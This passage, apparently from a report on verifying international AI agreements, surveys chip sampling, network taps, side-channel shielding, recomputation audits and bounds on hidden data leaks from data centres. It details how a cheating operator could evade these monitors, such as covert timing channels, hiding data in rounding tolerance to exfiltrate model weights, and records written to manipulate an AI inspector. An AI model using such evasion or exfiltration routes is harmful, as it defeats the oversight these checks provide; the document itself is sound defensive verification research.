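Sampling would therefore work well against a developer that needed 10,000 altered chips for a hidden training run, if the tests could detect the change. It would probably miss the single altered chip that a spy might need to steal a model. It would also miss a weakness in the approved design that both sides had overlooked, since every sampled chip would match the design. Tampering by the owner after delivery is a separate problem, for which Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections at data centres.

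A sceptic would reply that each safeguard depends on another. Sampling works only if the design is sound, a sound design helps only if the factory builds it faithfully, and a genuine chip still needs an enclosure that can withstand a state with physical access to it. Petrie and colleagues accept much of this. The original idea for flexHEG was a device that enforced agreed rules by itself, so that no authority would need to know where it was. They concluded that this would probably be infeasible at first, partly because nobody could justify trusting a device that much without long experience of it. Early versions would need inspections, and therefore a register of who owned each chip and where it was.

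Ansari responds by aiming for a lower standard, like that of the IAEA, which tries to ensure that cheating leaves evidence but does not make it impossible. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be slow and expensive even for a state, so a hardware monitor could be useful without being perfect. This argument is convincing for tampering after delivery. But Ansari considers a backdoor planted in an entire production run the more serious threat from states, and such a backdoor might leave nothing unusual for an inspector to find.

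A regulator supervising companies in its own country may reasonably trust the chipmaker, especially if independent experts can review the design. The United States and China would find this much harder, and neither could be sure of the other's chips in time for a treaty. They could avoid part of the problem, without having to trust the same chip, if each side checked the results on computers it had bought itself.

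## Recording what enters and leaves the data centre

To use a data centre, its operator must send in instructions and data and get results out. In a large AI data centre, nearly all of this traffic travels over a small number of optical fibres. A verifier that records the traffic on those fibres with its own equipment doesn't have to rely on reports from the prover's drivers, monitors or chips.

Stock exchanges already use network taps this way. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives the example of the German exchange, which has dozens of devices that copy and timestamp traffic, because regulators want complete records and some traders try to hide what they do. An AI data centre is a harder case because the operator must not be able to tamper with the record, and the verifier must not be able to use the tap to read customers' conversations or steal the model.

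### One request through the Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, University of Oxford AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device meant to meet both conditions. The device sits between the data centre's internal network and the outside world, just inside the point where the operator removes the internet encryption. A large site would probably have many of them.

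Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot:

1. The operator's gateway decrypts the question and passes it to the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of the message's header (its addressing information) that a sender can choose freely, and releases the message on a fixed schedule. This removes places where someone could hide information.
3. The question goes to a server, where the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token typically leaves in its own message of about 200 bytes, which passes through the device in the same way.
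4. The device hashes the contents of the messages in groups. Each hash is a commitment to everything in its group.
5. The hashes travel to the verifier over a separate fibre. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy, and each side notes the time when a hash arrives.
6. The prover stores the messages and an index of which hash covers which messages.

For example, if each hash covers 150 one-token messages and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. A verifier who later asks about that hash is entitled to have both answers and their questions checked.

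Until then the verifier has only hashes and arrival times. If each message were hashed separately, the verifier could recover a very short one by hashing every likely message until one matched. This would be trivial for a single token, since models typically have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Hashing 100 messages together solves this problem.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The prover recalculates every hash from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the verifier's equipment sent anything else. Both sides contribute to the random values for the headers, and each commits to its number before seeing the other's. Both sides do have to trust the splitters, but the simplest ones are just glass fibres fused together. An inspector can examine these under a microscope, which is far easier than inspecting a modern chip.

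The prover has to keep the messages for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, which would send out about 40 GB per second, or 1,260 petabytes per year. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Most of the data is repetitive packaging around each token, so a more efficient format could make it much smaller. Privacy law may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since the operator could not delete a customer's conversation and still answer questions about it.

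### Why a different record would not match

A prover that wanted to hide a conversation would need another record with the same hash. It could search in advance for an innocent record and an incriminating one that share a hash, but with a 256-bit hash this takes about 2^128 attempts. A million Bitcoin-mining chips, each calculating 200 trillion hashes per second, would need more than 50 billion years. Deleting the record does not help either. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) treats a missing record as a failed check, just like a record that doesn't match its hash.

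The verifier can use the hash to check a record of the data that crossed the cable, but not to check what produced that data. The prover could record an answer accurately and lie about which model generated it, so the verifier also needs some of the recorded work to be recomputed.

Together, these checks make it hard to benefit from undeclared work. Suppose the prover secretly trains a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter. If the prover sends the model elsewhere, the record will contain 1 TB of data that doesn't match any declared job. If the prover keeps it on site and uses it to answer requests, the answers will cross the tap and won't match those of the declared model. The prover could avoid both mismatches by sending out neither the model nor its answers, but then the model would be of little use.

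The argument is weaker when the valuable result is small. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not stop hidden computing inside the data centre, and that some information can still leak out. For example, a prover could fake server failures partway through an answer and use their timing as a signal. They estimate that this would carry about 1,000 bits a day, or a sentence or two of text. That would be too little to copy a model but enough to send out a password or a yes-or-no answer. The design also doesn't limit information hidden in incoming requests, because users can write whatever they like.

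The answers can leak much more data. Because GPU rounding varies from run to run, the verifier has to tolerate small differences in recomputed answers, as it does with training transcripts. A prover could use that tolerance to hide data in permitted answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. The design therefore depends heavily on making recomputation exact.

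### How much to put inside the boundary

The verifier can draw its boundary around the whole data centre or around smaller groups of servers. For inference, Cankaya suggests a boundary around each pod of a few hundred GPUs. A pod can hold complete copies of a large model, so the heavy traffic between its GPUs stays inside, and mainly requests, answers and files cross the boundary. A pod of 256 H100s might produce 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, that is less than 1 gigabit per second, which a cheap network card can handle.

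A boundary around each pod also restricts hidden training. At 40% utilisation, a pod of 256 H100s would take just over three years to perform 10^25 FLOP. To finish sooner, a prover would have to combine several pods, and the data they exchanged would pass through the taps. This protection is weaker for a lower threshold, since one pod could reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months.

If the declared job is a large training run, the pods have to exchange huge amounts of data all the time. The verifier can enclose all of them in one boundary, which is cheap but leaves more computing unobserved. Some of Google's pods contain over 9,000 AI chips, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place in one without crossing a tap between pods. The alternative is to tap the fast internal links, which costs more:

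| Where the taps go | What they can record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | All requests, answers and files going in or out | About 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Hashes of the datasets and models that servers load or save | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links between GPUs | Random samples of intermediate results | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| Copper links inside racks | Samples, if manufacturers help | No estimate, and at least a year before production |

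The estimate for the edge assumes a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, which Cankaya calculates would send out about 600 gigabits per second. It budgets for 100 times as much traffic because the mix at a real data centre's edge is uncertain. The parts would cost $885,000, excluding development, installation and security, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Optical splitters cannot capture traffic on the copper links within a rack, which is a growing problem because newer systems put more GPUs in each rack.

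A simpler approach is to slow the links enough that the GPUs can still serve users but can't train a large model together. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits affected training and inference differently enough to tell them apart. Amodo Design has built a prototype limiter. A speed limit could block some kinds of training, but it would leave no record of which model the GPUs ran or for what purpose.

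### What engineers have built so far

The Secure Gateway Device exists as a design and a small software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while the site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 320,000. The simulation was written in Python, a slow programming language, so the gap is less worrying than it looks. Other researchers have built devices that clean up message headers at 100,000 megabits per second, but those devices are designed for settings where everyone trusts the same owner. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the Secure Gateway Device in a few months.

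Hashing at full speed is possible but cumbersome. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests on a 400-gigabit link, using a server with a 32-core processor. The two fastest methods kept up when messages were at least 1,500 bytes long, but none kept up at 512 bytes or less. Single-token messages are shorter than that, although one pod's traffic would be far below 400 gigabits per second. Amodo also notes that this approach would need roughly one server per link, which is unlikely to be acceptable for a scheme with more than 10,000 links.

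Those two methods also use a secret key, and they resist forgery only while the key stays secret. This is a problem for the Oxford design, because the prover has to recalculate every hash and would need the key to do so. The one method in the test that needs no key reached full speed only with 9,000-byte messages. Cankaya and colleagues would instead use programmable chips costing about $4,000 each. They calculate that one chip could hash 410 gigabits per second without a secret key, using about 13% of the chip's capacity. Amodo plans to test such chips but has not yet done so.

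Getting honest records to match may be a harder problem. The same answer can produce different hashes if the network software divides it into messages differently, and Amodo calls finding a consistent way to represent traffic its most important open question. The prover would also have to explain other traffic, including remote logins, file transfers and maintenance data. A mismatch could come from a software bug or a deliberate violation, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise, a cheating prover could keep blaming its equipment, or a series of faults could wreck the agreement.

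### Other ways out of the building

Network taps work only if all data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the tapped fibres. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the other routes data could take. The main ones are radio emissions, signals on power cables, sound or electrical signals in the cooling system, vibrations through racks and floors, and hidden optical fibres. Someone could also carry a storage device out of the building. The survey gives priority to radio and power cables, because ordinary computer components can leak information through them without any hidden equipment.

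The survey does not try to stop every leak. At 5 kilobits per second, copying out a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years, so a verifier worried about stolen or smuggled models can tolerate a leak of that size. To keep leaks that small, the survey proposes several measures:

- metal enclosures around groups of racks, with filters on the power cables;
- gaps and vibration-absorbing supports between racks, and breaks in the cooling pipes;
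- deliberate noise to drown out hidden signals, with sensors listening for anything that should not be there;
- unannounced inspections, sometimes taking equipment apart.

The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Inspections could cost much more, because dismantling ten racks might destroy $40 million of equipment. The design comes from a three-week research project and still needs a prototype that experts can attack. A prover could signal 1,000 bits a day through fake failures, and a leak of 5 kilobits per second would carry more than 400,000 times as much, so the design does little against a prover who only needs to get a short message out.

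The prover could also tamper with the equipment directly, for example by running a cable around the tap or replacing the verifier's hashing processor. Cankaya assumes cameras, sensors or guards would record who enters, which devices they touch and whether anyone has moved the cables. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen splitters and other components.

This would still be a large imposition on a rival state, but the verifier doesn't need to stop every attempt, because a prover that wants to stay in the agreement has to escape detection every time. However, the prover can practise in secret on a copy of the equipment until it finds a method that works reliably.

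### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Taps only record traffic at the data centres where they are installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding undeclared data centres as a separate task for the verifier, alongside checking that the prover described its declared work accurately, that the work followed the rules, and that known data centres did no undeclared work. A cheater can choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so the chance of catching one is roughly the verifier's chance of success at its weakest task. Better taps at declared sites would therefore make undeclared sites more attractive to cheaters.

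Baker and colleagues drew on interviews with 18 experts to propose six layers of evidence, most of which do not rely on the prover's computers:

| Layer | False account of declared work | Undeclared work at a known site | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Yes | Yes | Only if the chips refuse to do forbidden work |
| Network taps and similar devices attached to chips | Yes | Yes | No |
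| Sensors for power, heat and other physical signs | Only with recomputation | Yes, if the work is large | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | If someone comes forward | If someone comes forward | If someone comes forward |
| Staff interviews | If someone reveals it | If someone reveals it | If someone reveals it |
| National intelligence | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The sensors can help detect hidden jobs that the taps might miss. A hidden job that sends out only one sentence leaves almost nothing in the traffic record, but the GPUs still draw power while they run it. The verifier can compare its own power readings with the power the declared work should need. It can also look for declared jobs that take suspiciously long, since the prover might be running something else on the same chips.

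Such comparisons are imprecise, and engineers still have to work out how efficiently each kind of job should run. An error of 5% in a cluster of 100,000 H100s equals 5,000 GPUs, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months at 40% utilisation. The sensors are also not fully independent of the taps, because a prover that gets past the guards could tamper with both.

Taps and sensors cannot find an undeclared site, so Baker and colleagues combine them with chip tracking. The verifier would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture until destruction. People with only a few chips could be exempt. A registry would make this easier, but it would work best for new chips because researchers have not traced millions of those already in use to the companies that own them. If servers were sealed and blocked forbidden work, as in some versions of flexHEG, a hidden cluster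 of them would also be useless for that work.

People can provide evidence about any of these violations. Building and running a secret data centre takes construction workers, electricians, technicians and managers, and some of them will know what it is for. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 such people, but 18% with 20. A state could reduce the chance further by keeping the group small and choosing people it trusts. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, although these programmes could start soon because they need no new technology.

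An inspector can interview several employees separately, ask them the same questions and look for inconsistencies, without relying on anyone to volunteer information. Interviews are less useful if the people who know a secret are good at lying or if the prover decides whom the inspector meets. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

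Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the prover's cooperation, using informants, intercepted messages and hacking, with satellite images as a supplement. But other countries may be unable to check what an agency says it has found, especially if the agency won't reveal its source. An intelligence report is therefore more useful as a reason to ask for an explanation or an inspection than as proof. The agreement would have to let inspectors visit suspected sites as well as declared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation.

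## Recomputing a random sample of the recorded work

Someone has to rerun some of the recorded work to check that the declared model produced the answers in a network tap's records. The records contain customers' conversations, and rerunning them requires the developer's model, so the prover won't let the verifier take copies of either off-site. Cankaya's system overview, which MIRI published as a working paper in June 2026, proposes rerunning the work in a sealed auditing environment at the prover's site. The environment could be as small as three racks of computers, cut off from every network except for a few links that both sides monitor.

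### One audit from start to finish

1. The verifier picks some of the hashes it has received at random and sends its choice into the auditing environment over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the recorded messages behind those hashes, says which job they belong to, and adds the details needed to run that job again.
3. Computers belonging to each side hash the messages and check that the hashes match.
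4. The computers rerun the job and compare the result with the recorded one.
5. They check whether the rules allowed the job, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. If their verdicts agree, a short result in an agreed format leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

A missing or mismatched record fails the check. If the rerun gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate. If the computers' results differ from one another, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate why.

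### How many jobs to check

Suppose a share p of the records break the rules and the verifier checks n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% rate | Highest rate consistent with a clean audit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
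| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, a verifier who checks 3,000 records learns as much about a set of ten billion as about a set of ten million.

The formula holds only if the prover commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, and cannot predict the selection. It also assumes that checking a record always detects any violation in it. If a check detects a violation only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

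The checks also have to be independent. Servers usually process many requests together in a batch. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a verifier that reruns 50 batches of 64 requests and counts them as 3,200 checks, which would catch a 0.1% violation rate 96% of the time. The 96% figure holds if the violations are scattered across batches. If the prover put them all into 0.1% of its batches, the verifier would effectively be making only 50 checks and would catch a violation about 5% of the time. Picking one request from each of 3,200 batches would avoid this problem.

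A small percentage of requests can still be a large number. Cankaya's system overview gives the example of 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1% is 17 million. Sampling can therefore show that forbidden work is not happening on a large scale, but it would almost certainly miss a single forbidden request.

### A budget for zero-knowledge proofs

Sampling also greatly reduces the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, because the prover only has to prove the jobs that the verifier picks. With these proofs, none of the verifier's machines would need to handle the prover's data, so Cankaya would prefer them to the auditing environment if they become practical.

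At zkLLM's speed, one GPU can make about 108 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. A hundred GPUs, or 0.05% of the example fleet, could make about 11,000. They would cover only one request in 1.6 million, but a day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, which could still be almost five million violations a day.

This estimate is probably too low. It treats each request as one proof, but zkLLM's timing was for 2,048 tokens, and Cankaya's paper on exact recomputation puts the average request at about 6,000 tokens, including the answer. If the GPU time for a proof grows in proportion to length, the same guarantee would take about 300 GPUs. Larger models would need more. Extrapolating from much smaller models, Cankaya estimates that proofs for a model 100 times as large would take ten times as much GPU time. If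 GPU time instead grew in proportion to the model's size, they would take 100 times as much.

Proofs that take less computation would help. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking a sample of the calculation instead of fully proving each answer.

### Deterring a cheater who has to stay hidden

Unlike someone attacking a website, a country that cheats on a treaty while pretending to comply can't afford repeated failures. Cankaya calls such a country a covert adversary, an idea borrowed from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay if

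q × L > G

where q is the chance of being caught, L is the loss if that happens, and G is the expected gain from cheating. If the gain is worth 10 and the loss would be 100, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter the cheater.

Repetition also favours the verifier. A verifier that runs 300 checks a day has only a 26% chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate on a single day, but a 95% chance over ten days. A prover that can fool an audit 90% of the time would have about a 4% chance of passing 30 audits.

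The argument is weaker for a violation that takes only a day, or for a state that expects a decisive advantage. It also depends on treaty partners being willing to respond when a cheater is caught, and better auditing equipment cannot make up for a partner that is unwilling. If the cheater's loss were only 12 in the example above, the verifier would need a detection chance of over 83%.

### Two suspicious sides in one room

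The auditing environment has to run a large AI model, which requires modern chips that neither side can fully inspect. In Cankaya's design, the prover, the verifier and a third party each install their own computers, preferably from different suppliers and with different software, so the two sides don't have to trust the same hardware. All the computers receive the same data.

The one-way link into the room has a laser but no light detector at the sending end, and a detector but no laser at the receiving end. The prover can also attach splitters to check that nothing travels backwards.

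Results leaving the room need more protection, because the verifier's computer has handled the prover's secrets. Passive splitters let each side see exactly what the other's device sends. A malicious device could still hide information in the timing or brightness of its signal, so the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at a different time. To let the verifier check that the prover hasn't altered the message, another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

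Even one's own computer is hard to secure when it has to run complicated software quickly. Each side therefore trusts a small, simple machine and gives the heavy work to ordinary AI hardware that it does not trust. The small machine sends the AI hardware the recorded question but not the recorded answer, so hardware altered to confirm whatever the prover claims has no answer to copy. A question could still contain a hidden cue that triggers a prepared false answer, but buying the AI hardware from unconnected suppliers would make that harder to arrange.

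Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, a research project in which a small device rechecks a processor's calculations before releasing its output. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype of the device in 3,543 lines of hardware code, which may be short enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it works as intended. But TrustGuard relies on everybody trusting that one device.

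Requiring all the computers to agree also has a drawback. The prover could make its computer disagree whenever an audit was about to reveal a violation, and the other two could not outvote it. The verifier would learn that something had gone wrong but would have to rely on the investigation to find out what.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

As with training transcripts, a rerun can differ from the original run because rounding makes a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost in rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the fours first, the total is 1,010. In a language model, a difference in the last digit sometimes changes which token comes next, and the rest of the answer can then be completely different.

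This looks random, but most of it isn't. In his paper on exact recomputation, Cankaya reran language models on rented Nvidia GPUs with standard software. The results were identical to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same:

- the model of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the format the server uses;
- the way the server splits the model across GPUs;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the GPU processes together.

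Normally, only the batch size changes while a model serves users. The software chooses the order in which it adds numbers to suit the amount of work, so a request in a batch of eight can give slightly different numbers from the same request in a batch of nine. For an exact rerun, the prover needs to log the batch size at each step, which is one whole number. If the server starts new requests while others are partway through, the prover also has to log the length of each request.

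The main exception was software that adds partial results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in some programs for compressed models, and switching to a different program fixed it for one of the models.

Knowing the order also lets a verifier reproduce a GPU's results without the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. For one of the model's two main kinds of calculation, the program's results exactly matched those of an A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the other, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test on 4,000 tokens. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Cankaya's paper won a best-paper award at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

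Rerunning 50 batches a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors at their normal speed. Cankaya expects the imitation to multiply that number by at least ten, so the verifier would need about 30. Checking ten times as many batches of much longer texts would take thousands of processors, still few compared with a fleet of 200,000 GPUs.

Comparing exact results can also reveal hidden work. If the prover adds an undeclared request to a batch and logs the old batch size, the rerun will often differ in the last digits. This test is unreliable, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 software gives the same result at any batch size. This makes an honest prover's results easier to reproduce but makes the test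 useless, so a treaty might have to specify which kind of software the prover uses.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found much the same pattern in software that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs matched, but changing the batch size or the type of processor shifted the results by about one part in ten million. In one compressed format, the results changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the batch. For that format, the prover would have to keep the whole batch, not just log its size.

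Using whole numbers throughout would avoid the rounding problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on a CPU and a GPU with this approach. But the paper compares its program's speed only with a slow version of the same program, so it is unclear how much the approach would slow down a commercial developer's models.

### Checking answers that do not match exactly

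A verifier can also allow small differences between the recorded and recomputed results, and check whether they are too large to be innocent. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to distinguish harmless rounding differences in the declared model from the use of different weights, lower precision or different settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DiFR test can reliably detect a model compressed to four bits per parameter from 300 tokens of output.

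Language models choose each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed to determine the random choices. Rinberg and colleagues log the seed and rerun the model with it. In their tests, rounding differences left more than one possible token in only about 2% of cases. Someone using the server to smuggle out data would have to hide it mostly in the choice between those possible tokens. If there are two possible tokens in each such case, the choice can carry one bit, which averages to at most about 0.02 bits per token across the whole output.

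With the full test, they calculate that hidden messages could use less than 0.5% of the capacity of the model's output. A server sending out about a terabyte a day would then need more than 200 days, instead of one, to leak a model of about a terabyte. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters. They assume that the log and the checking computer are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a company guarding against a hacked server, but a treaty would need something like the auditing environment to make them trustworthy.

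Training is harder to rerun exactly, and Cankaya has not tested the imitation program on it. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed. Training software more often adds results in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek uses a fixed order for its training, partly because this makes problems easier to trace, so developers may adopt reproducible software for reasons unrelated to treaties.

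### A limit on unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (ICML 2026) bases a verification scheme on these small differences. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through a device called a verifier interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the prover must show how well a permitted computation predicts them from the recorded inputs.

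Information theory gives a way to measure this. If a permitted computation gives a token a probability of q, the unexplained information in that token is

I = −log₂ q

A token that the rerun predicts with certainty contains zero unexplained bits, and one with a probability of 99.3% contains about 0.01 bits. A prover that replaced a token with part of a secret message would usually have to pick one with a low probability in the rerun, which would raise the total number of unexplained bits.

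With a limit of 0.01 unexplained bits per token, a billion tokens could leak up to 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB. That is enough for a long book but only about one part in 800,000 of a 1 TB model. However, a large data centre with 200,000 GPUs, which could leak such a model in less than three days at 0.1 bits per token, could still leak it in about 23 days at 0.01. Making the leak take ten years would require a limit of about 0.00006 bits per token.

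The verifier estimates the average from a sample, so the prover could hide a secret message by putting it in a few outputs. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a freely chosen token can carry almost 18 bits. If 0.05% of tokens did so, the average would still be below 0.01 bits per token. The verifier would have to set a limit for individual outputs as well as for the average, and check enough outputs to find the few that carry the message.

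The paper suggests three ways to do the recomputation without revealing secrets. The prover could do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could do it inside one that the prover controls, or the prover could supply zero-knowledge proofs.

Unlike simply passing or failing each record, this approach does not require the verifier to treat every rounding difference as a possible violation. It lets honest provers use imperfectly reproducible software while limiting how much a dishonest one could hide in the differences. Like network taps, though, the approach cannot stop an undeclared job with a one-word result.

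### Telling a fault from a violation

When a rerun does not match the record, a second rerun on another machine helps only if the error happened during the audit. If a stray particle flipped a bit in memory during the original run, no rerun will reproduce the recorded answer.

Suppose the verifier makes 11,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 honest records fails. The verifier will see about one failure a day even if the prover never cheats. A prover that broke the rules in another one in 10,000 records would raise this to about two a day, and the verifier would need more than a week of results to be confident of the difference.

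Cankaya wants the two sides to run tests first, so that they learn what ordinary faults look like, and to agree on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice. But a prover planning to cheat could make its equipment fail more often during the tests, so that later violations looked like ordinary faults. The paper leaves open what an investigation would involve.

### What the verifier could learn

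The auditing environment has to be much more leakproof than the prover's servers, because the verifier's own programmable computers handle the prover's secrets there, and leaking even a few bits could matter. But it takes up only a few racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Splitters and cross-checks stop the verifier's computer from openly sending out extra data, but it could still be programmed to leak information by failing on purpose. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit and suggests agreeing on a maximum number of faults. One bit may be too low, because if the verifier can see which of a day's 11,000 checks failed, the choice of check could carry about 13 bits. Ten such faults would be enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. The agreed maximum therefore has to be very low, or the prover has to hide which check failed.

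### Deciding whether the work was allowed

If the recomputation succeeds and everyone agrees on what the GPUs did, the computers can easily check whether the model is on an approved list by comparing its hash with those on the list. Deciding whether a conversation about chemistry was helping a student or someone making a weapon is much harder.

Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors that read the records inside the auditing environment and return only a short verdict. A research design called *Agentic Witnessing* limits its AI auditor to four replies: true, false, unsure or error. However, the records might contain text written to manipulate the inspector. The inspector could also flag permitted requests by mistake. If it did this for 0.1% of them, 11,000 checks a day would produce about 11 false alarms. If 0.028% of requests broke the rules, the same checks would include only about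 three real violations.

Keeping records lets the verifier examine them later with better tools. As long as the prover still has to keep the messages, a cheater would have to fool both today's software and whatever the verifier uses in five years.

A rule against large training runs may be easier to check than a rule about use. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, also from ICML 2026, proposes testing whether a data centre's work splits into many small, separate jobs. Ordinary inference does, because each answer depends only on a fixed model and one user's request, whereas the result of a training run on a trillion tokens depends on all of them. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the test while doing frontier training, even with algorithms designed to fool it, and that the developer would not have to reveal confidential information.

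Recomputation also doesn't show how much computing the original job used. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could exaggerate the amount to account for time its GPUs spent on something else. It might claim to have run a job more often than it did, or submit a program full of calculations that don't affect the answer and never run them. They consider the second trick the hardest to deal with. A rerun would give the right answer, and the verifier would think the GPUs had spent more time on declared work than they had.

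### How much of this exists

Splitters and one-way links are ordinary products, and exact recomputation works in the laboratory for small and medium-sized models. The program that imitates GPU rounding is slower than it needs to be, and it does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya expects adding support for them to be straightforward because it needs no new kinds of arithmetic.

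The auditing environment is still a plan. The system overview is a working draft with a request for experts to point out mistakes, and its open questions include how to install each side's computers securely and how to supply them with power without creating a hidden channel. The ICML paper on unexplained information sketches a plan for a prototype. Cankaya wants a system that can be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody will know whether these goals are realistic until engineers have built a complete version and a well-funded team has tried to cheat it.
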